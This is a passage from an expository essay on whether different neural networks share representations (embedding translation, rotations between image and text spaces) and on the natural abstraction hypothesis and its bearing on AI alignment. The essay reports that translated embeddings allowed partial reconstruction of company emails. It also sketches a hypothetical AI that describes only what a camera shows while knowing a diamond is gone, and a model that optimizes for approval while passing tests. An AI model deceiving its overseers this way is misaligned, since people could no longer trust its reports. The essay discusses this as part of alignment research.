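Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short texts per model. They then translated the vectors of new texts and found the closest of 8,192 vectors in the other model's space. Across the 20 directions of translation, the closest vector belonged to the right text 82% to 100% of the time. In six directions, the two models shared a basic design and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. The other 14 are more informative, because their untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

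Other programs could use the translated vectors too. An existing tool for reconstructing text from vectors recovered some information from up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, depending on the pair of models. An AI system judged whether each reconstruction revealed anything.

The translations were much less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, they matched the right text 1% to 60% of the time between models of different designs. Translation into the space of the image–text network CLIP succeeded at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, so Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs. In the pair they tested with less data, accuracy was 81% when one model supplied 50,000 vectors instead of a million, but 1% when it supplied 10,000.

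Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) provides evidence that a rotation relates the models. The success of vec2vec had left this open because vec2vec uses nonlinear networks. Dar's simpler method sorts each model's vectors into about 20 clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another. It then guesses pairs of vectors from these matches, fits a rotation to the guesses, and uses the rotation to improve the guesses. The final map is an average of rotations, so it is nearly a rotation. On the same models and the same kind of text, the method found the right match 96% to 100% of the time. It needed 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took days on a graphics processor. The instability of vec2vec therefore came largely from its training method rather than from a lack of shared geometry.

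Dar's method can still produce a worse solution depending on the starting clusters, as Marcos-Manchón and colleagues found when they used it to align the brain scans described in the previous section. They computed ten candidate rotations for each ordered pair of people and chose the set that agreed best when chained from person to person. This gave a success rate of 78%. With paired photographs, the rate was about 88% for both a rotation and an unrestricted linear map. Here too, a rotation captures nearly everything that a linear map can, and most of the remaining loss comes from having to guess the pairs.

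### Matching images and text without pairs

Most image and text networks don't meet the conditions of the rotation theorem for joint-embedding networks, so we need experiments to find out whether a rotation can match one network's representation to another's.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched names to whole classes of objects. For each class, they averaged a vision network's vectors for the pictures and a language model's vectors for short descriptions. They looked for the assignment of names to picture classes that best preserved the distances between classes. Ten classes allow 3.6 million possible assignments, few enough for a computer to check them all. Random guessing would get 10% of the names right on average. The best vision network got 80% right on one set of ten classes and 100%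 on another, using different language models.

An assignment that only nearly preserves the distances can be badly wrong. In one test where the best assignment was always correct, two common approximate methods got 34% and 38% of the names right. The method also worked on some larger sets, most of which had fewer than 40 classes. But Schnaus and colleagues had used the correct answers to pick sets on which the two networks agreed, so these results show only that such sets exist. When they also had to group the pictures without labels, they classified between 27% and 51% correctly, depending on the networks.

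A later method, GeoWarP, aligns individual images and captions (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*). It extends Dar's idea of matching clusters first, then alternates between pairing images with captions under the current rotation and fitting a new rotation to those pairs. The data doesn't need to include any image's own caption.

The score is the average share of captions that ranked ahead of the correct one, so chance is 0.5 and lower is better. Across 21 pairs of vision and language networks, vec2vec scored close to chance, mini-vec2vec scored 0.223 and GeoWarP scored 0.154. Among 1,000 captions, GeoWarP would place about 154 ahead of the correct one on average, while CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs, would place fewer than one. Coarse matching still worked when the images and captions came from different collections. The more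 similar two networks were by standard scores such as CKA, the better GeoWarP aligned them.

The average of 0.154 combines successes and failures. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, ran the same kind of search on 21 pairs, with five random starts for each. It failed in 68 of the 105 runs, with an error above 0.05. The search's internal score isn't a reliable way to identify these failures, because it can be high even when the search has matched the wrong captions.

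Yin and colleagues then combined the networks before searching. All the vision networks had processed the same images, and all the language models the same texts, so each group was easy to merge into one joint representation. They fitted one rotation between the two joint representations and used it to derive a map for every pair of networks. None of the 105 cases failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. The networks hadn't changed, so a usable map must have existed for all 21 pairs, and the earlier search had missed it in most cases. The joint representations were also more alike (a CKA of 0.73) than those of any single pair (0.48 to 0.68), perhaps because peculiarities of individual networks partly cancel out. The derived maps use at most 768 dimensions, so for larger networks they cover only part of the representation.

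How the text network is trained matters too. Balestriero and LeCun also tried their pair-free rotation on a set of 100 classes. With their good-view text network, the correct name was among the top five guesses for 64% of the pictures, compared with 56% for the best reported result using a language model of up to 8 billion parameters.

All these methods recover broad categories much better than fine distinctions. Yin and colleagues' maps raised the accuracy of naming pictures across ten data sets from 10.9% to only 19.6%. Accuracy remained poor for telling apart models of aircraft or traffic signs, even when the researchers fitted a rotation to true image–text pairs. For distinctions like these, even the best rotation they could fit doesn't align the two representations, so the lack of known pairs is not the main obstacle.

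## Do different predictors share concepts, and does AI alignment need them to?

Two predictors can store very different things and still have some variables in common. For example, one predictor of a gas in a sealed container might track the average speed of the molecules and another the pressure on a wall, but we can work out the temperature from either. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, such cases are typical, and a wide variety of minds will learn to use the same high-level concepts, or abstractions, because of how the world is structured.

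The alignment researcher John Wentworth has done the most to develop the hypothesis. The usual argument for it is that distant parts of the world affect one another in only a few predictable ways. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. The position of each hair on the cat also has effects, but noise swamps them before they can matter to the mouse. A dog watching the chase would track the same few facts.

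### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a predictor uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell's paper, which the first section mentioned, defines the latent variables that different predictors can be sure of sharing. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
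- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions for two well-separated regions of the gas. We can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by observing those in the other.

Suppose Ann and Ben make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Ann can be sure her latent is a function of Ben's, whatever Ben's is, if and only if hers is natural.

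The "if" part has a short proof. Given Ben's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Ann's latent, so Ann's latent is independent of itself given Ben's. A variable that is independent of itself must be constant, so each value of Ben's latent allows only one value of Ann's. For the "only if" part, Ben could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Ann's latent is then a function of Ben's only if X₁ determines it. Ben could also have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it as well.

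It follows that two natural latents for the same observations are functions of each other, so they carry the same information, though perhaps in different forms. An exact natural latent is also the minimal sufficient representation of X₁ for predicting X₂. It is sufficient because it mediates between X₁ and X₂. It is minimal because X₂ reveals its value, so a predictor that merged two of its values would lose information about X₂. Every optimal predictor of one part from the other must therefore contain it.

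The theorem also has an approximate form. Suppose X₁ and X₂ still share *a* bits of information given Ben's latent, and either part alone leaves at most *b* bits of uncertainty about Ann's latent. Then Ben's latent leaves at most *a* + 2*b* bits of uncertainty about Ann's.

### Two thousand tosses of one coin

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with the coin of unknown bias, tossed 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The second batch usually has the same majority, heads or tails, as the first, and on average it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority, and a more careful calculation halves this limit. With batches of three tosses, the second batch would leave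 0.77 bits of uncertainty, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing.

The majority is easy to recover from either batch, but it isn't a natural latent because it doesn't satisfy mediation. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second probably had about 900 too, which you couldn't predict from "mostly heads" alone. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one bit of that.

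The bias accounts for all 3.9 bits the batches share, but neither batch determines it exactly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how much one batch leaves out. Adding the second batch doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimated bias and so reduces the uncertainty by half a bit, however long the batches are. The bias is therefore a natural latent only to within half a bit. This error matters less as the batches grow, because the shared information keeps increasing, reaching about 8.9 bits with a million tosses in each batch.

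We could try to remove the error by keeping only the leading digits of the bias, which either batch alone nearly always determines. A commenter on *$500 bounty problem* asked whether some standard procedure of this kind can turn any approximate natural latent into one that is a definite function of the data and almost as good. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in 2025, but Alfred and Jeremy reported a fatal flaw in that proof in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*.

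*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (August 2026) gives a new proof, found with the help of language models and checked by computer. It shows that the new latent's total error is at most a fixed multiple of the old one's. The multiple was initially 1,771, but contributors soon reduced it to 96. The bias has a total error of one bit, half a bit for each batch, so the theorem allows an error of up to 96 bits for batches that share 3.9 bits. Numerical tests suggest the true multiple is about 2, which would make the result much more useful.

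### How often do the conditions hold?

In a noisy world, exact natural latents almost never exist. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains this with two measures from the 1970s. Gács–Körner common information is the most information that two people can each extract from their own observations while being certain to agree. Wyner common information is the least information a variable must hold about the observations to make them independent given that variable. The observations' mutual information always lies between these measures, and an exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal.

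If Ann and Ben see the same fair coin toss, they share one bit by every measure. If Ben sees an unrelated toss one time in a hundred, the mutual information drops only to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner information drops to zero, because every combination of results is now possible and they can't be certain to agree on any informative fact. If Ben's result instead differs from Ann's 10% of the time, their mutual information is 0.531 bits, but a variable needs 0.873 bits to explain why their results agree so often.

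Approximate natural latents are more common. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates the best trade-off for two observations with a joint Gaussian distribution. If their correlation is 0.9, they share 1.2 bits. A latent that explains all of this leaves 0.46 bits that one observation alone can't supply. The best compromise has an error of 0.18 bits on each condition. As the correlation approaches 1, that error rises to only about 0.21 bits, while the shared information grows without limit. But if the correlation is 0.5, the observations share only 0.21 bits, and a latent that explains all of this leaves 0.29 bits that one observation alone can't supply. We should therefore expect good natural latents where many observations carry information about the same quantity, such as the temperature of a gas, and poor ones where two observations share little information.

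The theorem also assumes that Ann and Ben make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that a small difference in their predictions can make their natural latents very different. A million random bits enter a channel. Ann is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Ben is almost sure that the output is unrelated to it, but each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Ann's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Ben's is empty. Yet the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. If Ann is right, Ben will accept her theory after about 50 copied bits and then predict the rest as well as she does.

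Two predictors can therefore differ only slightly in average log loss and still use completely different concepts, as the permuted classifiers did. The post partly fixes this by constructing the latents differently, so that Ann and Ben agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of a latent implies about the message. In practice, a sensible predictor in Ben's position would probably keep both theories rather than settle on one set of concepts.

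*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) describes a rival to the theory of natural latents, developed by Sam Eisenstat, that uses different assumptions to determine when two agents will have the same latent variables.

### When different goals keep the same information

A predictor with limited memory has to choose what information to keep, and the choice depends on what its predictions are for. The essay *Natural Abstraction* examines when agents with different goals would keep the same information. In its model, an agent sees the state of its environment but can pass on only one of a few messages, then chooses an action knowing only that message. The agent's abstraction is how it groups states into messages.

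If the goals can be anything, they agree very little on which grouping is best. By the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem, if two different groupings have the same number of groups, each serves some goal better than the other does. In the earlier coin example, the gambler waiting for three heads and the gambler waiting for three tails would want different two-message summaries.

Agents can agree on a small summary in a world where the same information helps them get whatever they want. One of the essay's examples amounts to a machine with two dials, one with four settings and one with five. The agent can read the dials but not turn them. It can get any outcome it wants by naming the current setting of either dial, but the four-setting dial fails 1% of the time.

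With four messages, every agent should report the four-setting dial, which gives a 99% chance of success. To report the five-setting dial, it would have to merge two settings, which would lower the chance to 80%. With five messages, every agent should report the five-setting dial, which always succeeds. Agents with the same number of messages therefore choose the same dial, whatever their goals, but the abstraction chosen with five messages has nothing in common with the one chosen with four. If a human has four messages and an AI has five, the AI doesn't need the human's concept.

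Another of the essay's examples is more encouraging. All agents agree on the best grouping when they have four messages, disagree when they have between five and thirteen, and agree again at fourteen. But the finer groupings only subdivide the original four groups and improve the results only slightly. The essay doesn't settle which kind of example the real world resembles. Its model doesn't include distance between parts of the environment, so it can't be used to test the argument about the cat and the mouse.

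The essay also proves a weaker result about most goals. If one grouping makes more outcomes achievable than another, in a precise sense, it is more likely to be the best choice for a randomly chosen goal. This resembles the argument that agents with very different goals tend to seek power because power keeps their options open. Some information is useful for almost any purpose, so agents should tend to converge on it.

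### What alignment could gain

If the hypothesis is right, concepts such as "person" and "harm" have counterparts inside a capable AI, and developers can look for them. *The Plan* (2025) describes a strategy that relies on these counterparts. Researchers would learn enough about abstraction to interpret networks reliably, look for a good target among the AI's internal concepts, and then redirect the AI's search process towards it.

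*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) explains how the theorem could help researchers interpret a network. Suppose two sets of die rolls are independent given some of the network's activations, and a researcher can estimate those activations from either set alone. Then the activations must carry approximately the same information as the quantity people call the die's bias. The researcher can identify what the activations correspond to by checking these two conditions instead of guessing from examples.

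Shared concepts would also help developers convert tools built for one model, such as a detector for a particular concept, for use in another. But the theorem guarantees only that both networks contain the same information, and a detector also depends on how that information is arranged. Activation swaps between language models have worked fairly well for simple facts, but maps between image and text networks have done poorly on fine distinctions. Detectors that depend on fine distinctions may therefore have to be rebuilt for each new model.

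A third problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows rather than what people would believe. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond, and its owners check on it through a camera. If they train the AI by rewarding answers that look right, it may learn to describe what the camera shows, even when it has other evidence that the diamond is gone. The owners would like to read whether the diamond is there directly from the AI's internal state, but if the AI's concepts are unlike theirs, that state may not represent the diamond's presence in any simple way.

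A comment in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper applies the theorem to this problem. Suppose people and the AI make the same predictions about some future observations. If the AI's latents satisfy mediation and the human concept satisfies redundancy, the human concept is a function of the AI's latents. After the AI gathered evidence, people could then work out what they wanted to know from its latents, without seeing the evidence themselves.

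The limitation, also described in the same comment, is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy, every camera shows the same picture as before. The redundancy condition then fails, so the theorem offers no guarantee in the case that makes the problem hard.

### The case for natural abstractions, and its critics

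The best evidence for the hypothesis is that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. A few examples can't single out one concept from all the possible ones, so a baby must already have a short list of candidates that closely matches the speaker's. Researchers also keep finding recognizable human concepts in neural networks that nobody designed to contain them. An optimist can add that the theory doesn't require whole representations to match. If the shared concepts include the ones people need to describe their goals, differences elsewhere may not matter.

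Human values might even be a natural abstraction, in which case quite simple alignment methods could work. This is the most hopeful version of the argument, and nobody has good evidence for it.

In 2023, critics who had formalized several of Wentworth's early theorems raised objections, many of which Wentworth accepted. One was that the theorems cover information but not how a mind encodes it. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function can contain all the information in the input, even though no one can recover the input in practice. An AI could likewise contain a human concept that no one could extract. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and had already begun to work on it. The 2025 theorem still proves only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it.

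Another objection was that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room. We can tell which side from either particle's position, so the side is redundant information. But physicists might equally describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, and then we can tell the side only from the midpoint. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which strongly favours dividing the world into separate regions of space and time. The critics were not convinced, because the midpoint is also a reasonable thing to describe. The 2025 theorem does not settle the question either, because it assumes that the two agents already agree on the parts.

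The critics also objected that the early theorems dealt with infinite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy, so an infinite limit would discard it along with most of the concepts people use. Wentworth agreed, and the later theorem addresses much of this objection because it has explicit error bounds for finite data.

They also worried that several years of theory had produced few experiments, and that readers might take the theorems as proof of the broader hypothesis. Wentworth conceded that one of his claims had been too strong. He also defended working informally, arguing that premature rigour can fix the wrong definitions in place. That is reasonable for generating ideas, but the central claim still needs evidence from elsewhere. Comparisons of trained networks now provide some, and it is much stronger for shared broad categories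 than for shared fine detail.

### What convergence would mean for AI risk

Trask draws much stronger conclusions from the experiments on swapping activations between language models. He argues that if different networks keep finding the same concepts, then training gathers concepts from the world rather than creating them. He thinks the supply of concepts is limited, so AI capabilities will probably level off when it runs out. A self-improving AI would be like an oil rig that gets better at drilling but can't add oil to the ground. He concludes that the worst risks of self-improving AI are smaller than many people fear, though he accepts that other safety concerns remain.

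The argument doesn't show that predictors with the same concepts have the same abilities. Two chess players can share every concept in the game, and one can still win every time by searching further ahead. New abilities can also come from combining old concepts. Even if the number of concepts is finite, nothing in the experiments suggests that humans already have nearly all of them. The networks may also agree partly because they share training data.

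Trask also argues that understanding the inner workings of networks is "probably solvable", because concepts are stable enough for researchers to move them between models. He expects this to let developers build AIs that are very capable at beneficial things and incapable of harmful ones. Stable concepts are easier to study, which gives his first point some support. But a map between two networks doesn't explain either of them, just as someone could learn to convert one unknown script into another without being able to read either. And a concept such as "toxin" is relevant to both medicine and poisoning, so finding it in a network doesn't separate the good uses from the bad.

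### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Even if an AI's concept of human values matched ours perfectly, that would not make the AI act on those values. A representation supplies information for a decision, and the rest of the system determines how to use it. A con artist needs an accurate idea of what the victim wants, but uses it to cheat them. Two gamblers can store the same number of heads and calculate the same chance of another, while one bets on heads and the other on tails.

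This is why *The Plan* includes redirecting the AI's search as well as finding a target for it. Redirecting the search assumes that the AI has a search process with a replaceable goal, which the theory of natural latents doesn't show. The target also has to be the right one. Human writing contains plenty of evidence about what people approve of and about what is good for them, so an AI might have a clear concept of each. But the two usually go together, so developers could easily point the AI at approval by mistake. If the AI has both concepts, it is at least possible to correct the error.

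Alignment doesn't strictly require shared concepts. Developers already shape the behaviour of language models by rewarding good answers, without first locating any concept inside them. But if they can't interpret a model's internal state, they have to judge it by its behaviour in tested situations, and a model that optimizes for approval may behave just like one that optimizes for people's welfare until the two goals require different actions. If the natural abstraction hypothesis turns out to be false, developers may have to deliberately train AIs to use human concepts instead of expecting AIs to learn them on their own.
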